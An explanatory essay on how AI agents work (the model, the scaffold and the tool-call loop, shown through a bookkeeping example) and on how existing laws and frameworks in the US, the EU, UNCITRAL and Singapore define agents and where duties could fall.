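# Regulating AI agents: how the law can define an agent, and how access to model APIs can be controlled

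## How a model behind an API becomes an agent

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as booking a trip, fixing a faulty program or paying a bill. Lawmakers have taken an interest in agents as companies have begun to connect them to email accounts, code and money. Writing rules for agents is awkward because the work of building and running one is often split among several companies. One may run the model, another may write the software that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a third may deploy the resulting agent. How these parts fit together determines what a rule can reasonably require of each company.

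### The parts

A *model* is a trained network that turns an input into an output, most often text into text, and on its own it does nothing else. Many of the strongest models run on their developers' computers, and customers reach them through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a request and receive the model's output. A *tool call* is an output in a fixed format that specifies an action for the surrounding software to carry out, such as searching a database or sending an email. The *scaffold*, which engineers also call a harness, is the software that carries out the call, returns the result and calls the model again. A *permission* is an action that someone has technically enabled the system to take, for instance by giving the scaffold a password or a payment key.

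The model outputs requests to use tools, and the scaffold carries them out. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models. With each call to the model, the developer's software sends a list of tools, giving each one's name, purpose and arguments (the details it needs, such as an amount or an address). The model's output may name one of these tools and fill in the arguments, and the developer's code then performs the operation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for the GPT models. Describing a tool to a model is therefore separate from holding the permission needed to run it. A developer could describe a payment tool without connecting it to any bank, and the model would output payment requests that the software couldn't carry out.

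### One run, step by step

Suppose a software firm sells a bookkeeping agent, and a furniture shop subscribes to it. The scaffold runs on the firm's server and has permission to search the shop's invoices and to pay up to £1,000 at a time from the shop's bank account. The shop's bookkeeper types an instruction to find the timber supplier's overdue invoice and pay it.

| Step | What happens | What the model provider sees | What stays on the builder's side |
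|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and first request | The scaffold sends the instruction with descriptions of two tools, one for searching invoices and one for paying | The instruction and the tool descriptions | The code behind the tools, the bank key, the invoices |
| 2. First tool call | The model outputs a call to the search tool, with the supplier's name and the status "overdue" | The call and its arguments | Nothing yet |
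| 3. Execution | The scaffold searches the invoices | Nothing | The search and every record it touches |
| 4. Second request | The scaffold resends the exchange so far and adds the result: invoice 1182, £640, the supplier's account number | The result, as the scaffold words it | Any records the scaffold leaves out |
| 5. Second tool call | The model outputs a call to the payment tool, with the amount, account and invoice number | The call and its arguments | Nothing yet |
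| 6. Execution | The scaffold checks the £1,000 limit, asks the bookkeeper to confirm, and instructs the bank | Nothing | The check, the confirmation, the bank's reply |
| 7. Third request | The scaffold resends the exchange and adds the words "payment accepted" | Those words | Proof that a payment took place |
| 8. Stop | The model outputs a closing message with no tool call; the scaffold displays it and ends the run | The closing message | Whatever the bookkeeper does next |

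Steps 2 to 4 and steps 5 to 7 are the same cycle, which engineers call the agent loop. A longer task repeats the cycle more times. In Anthropic's API, every response includes a "stop reason", and the scaffold continues the loop as long as that reason is a request for a tool. Any other stop reason, such as a final answer, a length limit or a refusal, ends the loop.

The provider sees the whole run as three requests and three responses, with details including the goal, the payee and the amount. But Anthropic states that its model receives only the description of a builder's tool and the result the tool returns, never the code in between. The provider therefore cannot tell from this traffic whether the bookkeeper confirmed the payment or the scaffold skipped that check. It also cannot tell a real bank from a dummy one that the software firm uses for testing if both return the same words.

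Tools that the provider runs itself are an exception. Anthropic runs web searches, page downloads and some code on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before the customer receives a response. In those cases the provider operates a small loop and can see what happens inside it.

### Why the same API serves a chatbot and an agent

The bookkeeping agent and an ordinary chatbot can use the same model through the same API, because the model keeps no memory between requests. In *You Should Write An Agent* (2025), the programmer Thomas Ptacek calls the model "a stateless black box". A chatbot program creates the appearance of a conversation by storing everything the person and the model have written and resending it with each new message. The scaffold does the same in steps 4 and 7. In a chatbot, a person types the next message, whereas in an agent, a program produces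 it by executing whatever was requested in the model's last output.

Ptacek's essay also shows how little code separates a chatbot from an agent. He starts with a 15-line chatbot on OpenAI's API and adds a few dozen lines. These describe one tool, "ping", which tests whether a computer on the internet responds, and add a function that runs it and a loop that continues while the model's output contains tool calls. When he asked the finished program to describe his connection to Google, it followed a plan in the model's output and pinged three Google addresses, none of which appeared in his code. Crawshaw's *How I program with Agents* defines an agent in nine lines of code, as a loop with a model call inside it. Willison (2025), in *You should write an agent*, says this exercise is now the "hello world" of AI engineering, the first program a beginner writes.

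Scaffolds this short can make capable agents. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, researchers at Princeton and Stanford maintain a coding agent whose core is about 100 lines long. They report that it solves more than 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, when it runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent can also work without the tool-calling format. According to SWE-bench, version 1 extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, and only version 2 uses tool calls. A rule that applied only to customers who send tool descriptions would not have covered customers running version 1.

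A few dozen lines of code are not enough to make a dependable product. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists what a working agent needs besides the loop: a safe place to run code, a way to hold credentials, a way to resume after an interruption, and a record of each step. Anthropic sells this infrastructure, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. Still, the list is plausible for agents that run for hours, and it helps explain why the providers started building scaffolds.

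### From hobby scaffolds to hosted agents

In 2023, the people turning models into agents were mostly enthusiasts. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards published that March, called OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to break a goal into steps and attempt them. The APIs of the time had few features for this. Anthropic describes its 2023 interface as "tokens in, tokens out" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). Customers sent a prompt, received a completion and had to build the rest of the agent themselves.

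The providers then began to supply the missing pieces. OpenAI added function calling, its name for tool calls, in June 2023. In October 2024 Anthropic released a computer-use feature that lets a model output mouse clicks and keystrokes in response to images of a screen. In March 2025 OpenAI released its Responses API, which made web search, file search and computer use available through a single request (VentureBeat, *OpenAI unveils Responses API, open source Agents SDK*). Later that year it released AgentKit, a set of tools for building agents (InfoQ, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 Introduces GPT-5 Pro API, Agent Kit, and More*, 2025). But up to this point, builders who wanted a model to use their own tools had to run the loop themselves or assemble it from a kit.

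In 2026 the providers started to run the loop as well. Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in public beta in April (Tarre, *Anthropic launches Claude Managed Agents in public beta*, 2026). Google now sells a comparable service. Its *Antigravity agent* documentation describes an agent that, after one API call, runs code, manages files and browses the web on a machine that Google hosts. OpenAI followed with a public beta in September. The customer names a model, a task, some tools and a place for the code to run, and a single call creates the agent (OpenAI, *Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI charges the usual price for the model and tools, and nothing extra for the scaffold.

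The older route remains open at all three companies. Google's interface makes the choice unusually visible. *Interactions API*, by Çevik and Schmid, explains that a developer gets either a model or an agent depending on which name they pass. That parameter is not a ready-made legal boundary, because it marks only the agents that Google hosts. The software firm in the invoice example could keep passing the name of a model and run the loop on its own server.

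Hosting an agent does give the provider more information about it. If the software firm moved its agent to Anthropic's service, Anthropic would handle the resending in steps 4 and 7 and keep a log of every model call, tool call and result. OpenAI likewise retains the state of each session in its Agents API and does not offer zero data retention there, even to customers who run the agent's code on their own machines. But Anthropic allows customers to keep the agent's code, files and network traffic inside their own systems, so it might still not see the payment in step 6. And OpenAI publishes the code of the scaffold behind its Agents API, so a builder can study it and run a similar one independently.

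### The parties

The invoice example has five roles, each filled by someone different. The *model provider* runs the model and sells access to it. The software firm is the *agent builder* because it combined the model with a scaffold, tools and permissions. The furniture shop is the *deployer*, which puts the agent to use, and the bookkeeper is the *user*, who gives the agent a goal. The bank is a *service operator*, which owns a system on which the agent acts.

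*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides the roles differently. It names a model developer, a "system deployer" and a user, and treats services such as the bank as third parties. The system deployer both builds and operates the agent. Separating the builder from the operator is useful here because they know different things. The shop may not know how the scaffold checks a payment, and the software firm may know nothing about the shop's suppliers.

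The roles can also overlap. In one of the white paper's examples, an app developer builds a scheduling assistant on an OpenAI service that already connects the model to tools. OpenAI is then the model developer and shares the role of system deployer. This overlap is common with hosted agents. A hobbyist may instead download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run it with a home-made scaffold. That person is the builder, deployer and user, and there is no API provider to regulate.

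### What to call an agent, and where to intervene

A regulator needs to decide what counts as an agent, and the industry has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' descriptions. OpenAI refers to "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic to systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The two descriptions can classify the same system differently. For example, suppose a fixed script collects the shop's invoices every Friday, uses a model to pick out the overdue ones, and pays them. It arguably fits OpenAI's description because it accomplishes a task independently, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because the script determines the order of the steps and the model directs nothing.

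Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute much of the trouble with legal and policy definitions to confusing a model's capability with the software around it. In their view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model with a loop and the power to alter a database has a great deal. The invoice example supports this, since the same model could also run a chatbot. Their claim that autonomy is a difference in structure and not a matter of degree is harder to accept, because Ptacek's ping program and the bookkeeping agent share a structure, but only the bookkeeping agent can spend money. Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems, only differences in the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the setting, adaptability and independence from supervision. Their description may well be more accurate, but legislators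 would still have to decide how much of each is enough to make a system an agent.

The other decision is which party in the chain should bear a duty. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and discovers too late that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, and the deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have withheld the authority to buy, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent, so each of the four can blame the others.

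The same holds if the bookkeeping agent pays a forged invoice, but a regulator can reach some of the parties more easily than others. A model provider may serve many builders, so one duty on the provider would affect many agents at once, but the provider cannot see step 6 when the builder runs the scaffold. The builder controls that step completely, and may be a software firm with a compliance department or one person with a hundred lines of code.

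## What existing laws and bills call an agent

A duty on model providers or agent builders has no effect until the law settles which systems the duty covers. Few laws in force define an AI agent. Some older laws define an "electronic agent" or an "automated system", and the European Union's AI Act covers agents under a broader term. Legislators wrote these definitions for different purposes, and one that works well for its own purpose may fail badly for another.

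### What a legal definition has to do

In most cases, a definition should make clear whether a system is an agent before the duty applies. Suppose a law requires the builder of any agent to record every action the agent takes. The firm that sells the bookkeeping agent needs to know before launch whether the law covers its product, because it cannot create the records afterwards. If the definition depended on whether the system had caused harm, the firm would find out too late.

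The answer should also be easy to find. An inspector can tell whether a system can make payments by looking at its tools and bank credentials, but expert witnesses would have to judge whether it "reasons", and they may well disagree.

Builders have a motive to avoid a burdensome duty, so a trivial change to a product should not take it outside the definition. If a law covered only systems that act without human approval, a builder could add a confirmation button that users soon learn to click without reading. New technology can also create similar gaps unintentionally. In 2023 a drafter might reasonably have defined an agent as a system that calls other software through an API. That definition would have missed the computer-use agents of 2024, which click and type on a screen.

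How broadly a law should define an agent depends on the definition's legal consequences. A law that keeps a contract valid when software made it can safely cover almost any program. A safety duty costs money to meet, so covering a system by mistake wastes money. A liability rule has to connect the system with a person who can pay, and a rule about access to websites has to define agents by something the website's owner can observe from outside. No single wording is likely to meet all these needs. A precise technical test is easy to check but also easy to design around, while a broad one stays useful for longer but leaves more cases in doubt.

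### The "electronic agent" in American contract law

American law has defined one kind of agent for more than 25 years. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute for states to enact, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that someone uses to start an action, or to answer electronic messages or other parties' performance, independently and wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted UETA.

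Congress used almost the same words in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code, but added that the software must act without an individual's review "at the time of the action or response". This matters when somebody approves actions in advance. If the bookkeeper checked a list of invoices on Monday and the software paid them on Friday, the software would be an electronic agent under E-SIGN. Under UETA, a party could argue that an individual had reviewed the payments.

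Neither definition mentions AI, learning or goals, so both cover very simple software. The official comment on UETA gives the example of an online bookseller whose website takes and confirms an order with no employee involved. In another example, a car maker's computer sends an order to a supplier when incoming data falls within pre-programmed limits, and the supplier's computer confirms it. A script that pays a shop's rent on the first of each month is also an electronic agent. These programs share only the fact that no person reviews the individual transaction.

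For contracts, this breadth is an advantage. The commissioners wanted to remove doubts about deals that no human had looked at. Under Ohio's version of the act, which Trellis reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. Covering the rent script does no harm, because the only consequence is that its payments and contracts remain valid. The test is also easy to apply, since it mostly requires checking whether a person reviewed a particular step.

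The word "agent" can mislead here because, in ordinary law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, describe an argument that the law can bind the humans behind a program only by making the program a legal agent. Under UETA, this step seems unnecessary, because the commissioners treat an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. E-SIGN leaves more to the courts. As the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, it protects a contract only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

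The commissioners also expected the technology to change, and their comment leaves courts free to read the definition to cover programs that might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Baker McKenzie considers the federal version broad enough for modern AI agents, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks shopping agents can probably bind their users under UETA. The forum adds that users may be able to undo a purchase if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, which gives sellers a reason to keep confirmation prompts.

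The definition has lasted because it is so broad, but that breadth makes it a poor basis for safety duties. If a state used it in a law requiring testing or incident reports, the law would also cover the bookseller's order page.

### Contracts, bots and defence budgets

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting to complement the electronic commerce laws of more than a hundred jurisdictions, according to the UN Information Service (2024). UNCITRAL defines an "automated system" as a computer system "capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention" of a human being. The system may be deterministic, like the rent script, or non-deterministic, like an agent built on a language model.

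The word "capable" makes this test different from the American one, which depends on how somebody uses the program. Under UNCITRAL's wording, a builder could not avoid the definition by adding a confirmation button if the system could still run with the button switched off. This makes the test harder to evade, but it also makes compliance harder to check, because an inspector would have to look for capabilities that the customer never uses.

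In a working paper on its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, UNCITRAL explains that systems designed to operate "autonomously" had raised doubts about existing contract law, since it may be difficult to explain their actions or trace them to the will of one party. The Model Law addresses this in separate articles on attributing a system's actions and on unexpected actions, rather than in its definition. This is sensible, because a broad definition can cover every system while later articles deal with the difficult ones. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

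California's 2018 bot disclosure law defines a bot as an automated online account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Defining a bot as an account is reasonable for that purpose, since the public sees the account, but it would work poorly for regulating agents in general. The bookkeeping agent would probably not be a bot, however much money it moved, because it pays invoices through a bank account that the shop's staff also use.

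Some rules don't need to define an agent. According to Baker McKenzie, a Californian statute enacted in 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation or foreseeability. Because the statute covers all AI, a court does not have to decide whether the system was an agent.

Congress included software agents in a statutory definition of AI but did not define them. The definition, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, became law in August 2018. It lists five kinds of AI, the fifth being a system "designed to act rationally". One example is "an intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by means such as planning, learning and acting. In his entry in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), Mark Dalton traces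 the definition to the Department of Defense's need for a shared vocabulary for planning, budgeting and buying technology. He explains that it favours comprehensiveness over precision.

A vague definition does little harm in a budget, but drafters reuse it. Of the four families of AI definition in the handbook, other legislation most often adopts this one unchanged. A bill on agent safety that did the same would include a phrase that was not written to decide who must comply.

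### One category for all AI in the European Union

European legislators chose not to define agents separately. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an "AI system" as a "machine-based system" designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent satisfies every element of this definition.

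Article 3(1) separates AI from ordinary software, but it does not separate agents from other AI. The most important word in the definition is "infers". The rent script falls outside the definition because it infers nothing, while the bookkeeping agent falls inside because its model works out from a typed instruction which tool to call. But a chatbot that only answers questions also infers its outputs, and the other elements of the definition don't exclude it. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" does not require a high level, and "may" makes adaptiveness optional.

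In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission confirms that "AI agent" has no legal definition. It states that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission sees broad agreement that an agent must process input from its environment and execute actions that may affect that environment, such as function calls. But it offers this as a description of how people use the term, and no duty depends on it. In July 2026 the Commission still called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

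Nannini and colleagues argue that the missing definition is deliberate and spares legislators from revising the law with each new design. In their view, how an agent is regulated depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that pays invoices is not automatically high-risk under the Act, but becomes so if it assesses people's creditworthiness. One that screens job applicants is high-risk, even though all of these agents could run on the same loop and model.

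Agency does matter in the rules for models. The Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These include models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate others using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of the annex covers a model's capabilities, and the Commission says the model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

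Annex XIII sets no threshold for autonomy or the number of tools, so a provider cannot tell from the text alone whether its model qualifies. This vagueness is easier to accept than it would be elsewhere, because the Commission must decide on each particular model and the provider then knows whether its model qualifies. A more serious problem is that autonomy and tool use depend partly on the scaffold, which varies by customer. The Commission can assess how well a model uses tools in general, but that reveals little about the permissions a particular agent has.

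### Singapore's two scales

Singapore has gone further than the EU in describing agents, though only in guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it in May and June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework states that there is "no consensus on what defines an AI agent", but that agents usually plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

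The words "usually" and "some" cause less trouble in Singapore's framework than they would in a statute, where a developer whose system had two of the features could not tell whether it counted as an agent. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company in doubt can therefore follow the guidance without first deciding whether its product is an agent.

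More useful for legislators is IMDA's distinction between two properties that the term "agent" tends to run together. An agent's *action-space* is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its *autonomy* is the degree to which it can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA describes four levels of involvement:

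- A person reviews and approves every action.
- The person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment.
- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

The bookkeeping agent asks for confirmation before it pays, so it belongs at the second level. If the software firm changed the scaffold to ask only about payments over £500, the agent would move to the third. Its action-space would not change, because it would still have the bank key and the £1,000 limit. A law that used only one of the two scales would leave out either this change or the bank key.

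IMDA has kept liability for harm separate from its framework. It convened a working group from the legal community, and the resulting paper on civil liability makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents*. The framework's description of an agent can stay loose because nobody's liability depends on it.

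### How far the definitions match real agents

Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap* (March 2026) tests such wordings against the technology by comparing eleven definitions with the documentation of six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They find four recurring errors. One is treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and the others concern the number of agents, learning, and the use of human terms.

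Under two official European descriptions, a system is agentic AI only if it has several agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, reserves the term for a system that coordinates multiple agents. A European Commission report on the industry similarly describes agentic AI as "a multi-agent system". The bookkeeping agent would fall outside both descriptions, even though it can spend the shop's money. Osmond and Jego are right that the number of models matters less than their tools and permissions. A builder could also avoid such a definition by merging several agents into one.

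The New South Wales government describes an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning". Osmond and Jego explain that most deployed agents run on a model whose parameters no longer change. When an agent appears to learn, the scaffold is often just resending stored text. A court that read "learning" in the strict technical sense would therefore exclude most current agents from the definition.

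Their complaint about human terms is weaker. They object to official texts that describe agents as making decisions or "judgment calls", and argue that this draws regulators' attention to a system's supposed reasoning and away from its permissions. That is a reasonable warning about where to look for evidence, but lawyers often use such words loosely, and so do the developers whose documentation serves as the standard here. The stronger objection is that an inspector can check a list of permissions far more easily than a claim about judgment.

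Osmond and Jego argue that regulators who define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5 systems" create a safe harbour, in practice an exemption, for agents at Level 3. These simpler agents use one model to plan and carry out several steps, and already have the loop and tools that make agents risky. The reasoning is sound, because the bookkeeping agent might well fall below a high threshold and, with its confirmation step removed, could still empty an account £1,000 at a time. But they name no law or guidance that sets the threshold at Level 4 or 5. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that definitions requiring several agents exempt capable single ones.

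The choice of texts also limits what the survey can show about law. One of the eleven definitions comes from a bank's press release and another from an academic working paper. Most of the rest come from guidance or non-binding principles, where loose wording does less harm than it would in a statute. The entry for Singapore relies on a general AI framework from 2020, although IMDA had published its framework for agents two months before the paper appeared.

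Osmond and Jego offer a replacement definition, and its flaws show how hard the task is. They define an agentic AI system as one that "pursues defined goals by autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". It uses tools, external systems and other agents, "with minimal human intervention" once someone has set the objectives. This corrects the error about multiple agents, but "perceiving" and "planning" are the kind of human terms they criticise, and "minimal" is again a matter of degree. They also require the system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this would exclude an agent built without guardrails, which is probably the kind a regulator would worry about most.

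### Whether agents need a category of their own

To illustrate the disagreement between the EU's approach and its critics, the table applies the wording of four definitions to three systems. It leaves out other limits; the American and UNCITRAL texts, for example, apply only to transactions or contracts.

| System | US "electronic agent" | UNCITRAL "automated system" | EU "AI system" | Singapore's usual features |
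|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script without AI that pays the rent each month | Yes | Yes | No | No; the framework focuses on agents built on generative AI |
| Chatbot that answers questions about invoices | Arguably, as nobody reviews its replies | Arguably | Yes | No; it only answers |
| Bookkeeping agent | Yes, at least for the steps nobody reviews | Yes, if it can run without confirmation | Yes | Yes |

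Only Singapore's description clearly separates the agent from both of the other systems, and it is not binding.

Supporters of a broad definition can reply that the law need not separate them. Every agent built on a model already counts as an AI system under EU law, so a builder gains nothing by rearranging the loop or renaming the product. Nannini and colleagues accept that tool use and multi-step planning amplify certain risks, but believe the existing framework addresses those risks in principle. They advise providers to spend less effort on classifying a system's design than on listing its external actions, the data it handles and the people it affects.

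Critics doubt that general rules will produce the right safeguards. Nannini and colleagues themselves cite The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which concluded that the EU's technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The technology policy committee of ACM Europe, a computing society, has raised similar concerns about human oversight. Osmond and Jego attribute the problem to the Act's concept of "intended purpose", because a provider can declare that an agent exists to pay invoices but cannot list in advance every step the agent will take. They also argue that the Act is unclear about who is responsible for an agent when one company supplies the model and another adds the loop and the database access.

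Much of this dispute depends on whether agents need duties that would make no sense for other AI. For example, a spending limit would be pointless for a chatbot with no access to money. "AI system" is too broad a term to trigger such duties, but legislators don't necessarily need the term "agent" either. A rule could apply to any AI system with permission to make payments, which an inspector can check from the system's credentials. The EU's definition is therefore adequate for bringing agents within the law, but legislators would need a further test for any duty that only agents should carry.

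### Why American drafters must be more exact

The Supreme Court has made vague definitions riskier in the United States. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Court set out in 1984, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress could use a loose term and expect the responsible agency to refine it as the technology changed. The Court overturned the doctrine in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous term means.

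Suppose Congress imposed a duty on AI systems that act "with minimal human intervention", and an agency published guidance saying that the law still covers a system that asks for a single confirmation click. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted that reading if it was reasonable. Now a software firm could ask the court to interpret the phrase itself, and judges in different parts of the country might disagree for years. The drafters of federal bills that bear on agents, such as Senator Warner's and the one from Senators Hawley and Murphy, all face this problem. State courts follow their own rules on deference to agencies, so the outcome may differ for state laws.

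In the introduction to the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia concludes that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies and must get them right in the statute. He notes that changing a few words, such as "decisions" to "outputs", can substantially alter a law's reach. His conclusion about agencies goes slightly too far. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can no longer rely on silence or ambiguity to leave a definition to an agency, but it can still expressly authorize the agency to define a term.

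Drafters who want a definition to last therefore have two main options. They can write an exact test and accept that it will become outdated, or they can state the purpose and outer limits and expressly authorise an agency to fill in the details. Congress could, for example, authorise an agency to list the permissions that bring an AI system under the law, starting with permission to make payments and delete records. The agency could then add to the list when a new way of acting appeared, as computer use did in 2024, without waiting for Congress to pass another law.

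## Choosing the properties that make a system an agent

The legislature, or an agency it leaves to fill in the details, has to decide which features of a system matter. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several sets of properties that they associate with agents, mostly to explain risks or compare systems and rarely to draft a statute. A drafter who borrows one of these properties should therefore check that an inspector could find it before launch and that a builder couldn't easily disguise it.

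### Four lists of properties

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) identifies four characteristics of agentic systems, each a matter of degree. *Underspecification* is how far a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in. *Goal-directedness* is how far it behaves as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. *Long-term planning* is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions about the distant future.

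Shavit and colleagues' four dimensions are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and settles on autonomy, efficacy (the ability to perceive and change an environment), goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent's survey has five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent in memory, context and intent).

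The lists overlap a good deal. The table groups their properties by the question each one answers and shows where an inspector might look for the answer.

| Question | Properties | What an inspector would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps? | Underspecification | Whether the code fixes the steps or the model's output selects them |
| What can the system change? | Directness of impact, efficacy, environmental interaction | Tools, credentials and spending limits |
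| How closely does anyone supervise it? | Independent execution, autonomy | Approval settings, and records of who approved what |
| What is it trying to achieve? | Goal-directedness, goal-directed behaviour, goal complexity | Instructions, training objectives, behaviour in tests |
| How long does it keep going? | Long-term planning, temporal coherence | Length of typical tasks, stored memory |
| How widely can it be used? | Adaptability, learning and adaptation, environmental complexity, generality | Results on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar settings |

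Directness of impact is probably the most useful property for a regulator. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, explains that a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. An inspector can mostly judge directness from the scaffold's tools and credentials. Underspecification is also fairly easy to check, and it separates the bookkeeping agent from the script that pays the rent, because a programmer fixed every step of the script.

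Goal complexity, adaptability and generality depend much more on the model, so they do little to separate an agent from a chatbot. Shavit and colleagues illustrate goal complexity by comparing a system that answers questions about programming and law with one that only sorts questions into those two subjects, but neither system acts on anything. A law that relied on these properties might cover a capable chatbot and miss a narrow program with access to a bank account.

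They may still help decide how much testing an agent needs. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, a developer can test a document summariser by comparing its summaries with human ones. It is much harder to judge whether a system has made a sensible trade-off between several long-term aims.

### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide each of their properties into levels from 0 to 5. They adapt the autonomy levels from the scale car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. They determine the efficacy level by combining the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. They rate four systems, including Waymo's self-driving car and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

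| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the ratings in each row separate instead of adding them up. Their ratings suggest that it would be a mistake for a legislator to regulate any system above a certain total, because a wide range of knowledge can make up for an inability to act. ChatGPT-3.5 would score 10 and AlphaGo only 7, although ChatGPT-3.5 is the less autonomous of the two. Separate ratings avoid this problem and also show how small the differences between systems can be. The tool-using model is only one level above ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and has the same rating for generality.

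The efficacy scale has three environments: simulated, mediated (where a human must turn the system's output into a real effect) and physical (where the system handles tangible objects). A payment through a bank's API fits none of them, because it is real, needs no human intermediary if the scaffold skips confirmation, and involves no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the tool-using Claude as acting mainly in a mediated environment, with some ability to shape the world more directly through API calls. But most current agents act through such calls, so a regulator who adopted the scale would need to add a category for them.

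Their paper is more helpful on what a law should assess. An agent's profile depends on its tools and surroundings as well as its model, and it can change after launch. Even a rating of the bookkeeping agent itself would therefore need revising if the software firm added a tool.

### A causal test of agency

None of these lists includes a way to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal. A 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it, which would include a thermostat.

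*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. A system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

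The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chance of reaching the cheese by choosing right is therefore:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

Choosing left gives only 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes the probability of finding cheese on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two figures swap, and a mouse seeking the cheese will start going left. Its choice responded to a change in what the choice achieves, so it counts as an agent's decision under the test.

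The mouse also adapts if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that the cheese is the mouse's goal and reaching the right square is only a means to it. Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of experiment into algorithms that change one part of a system at a time and record which other parts adapt.

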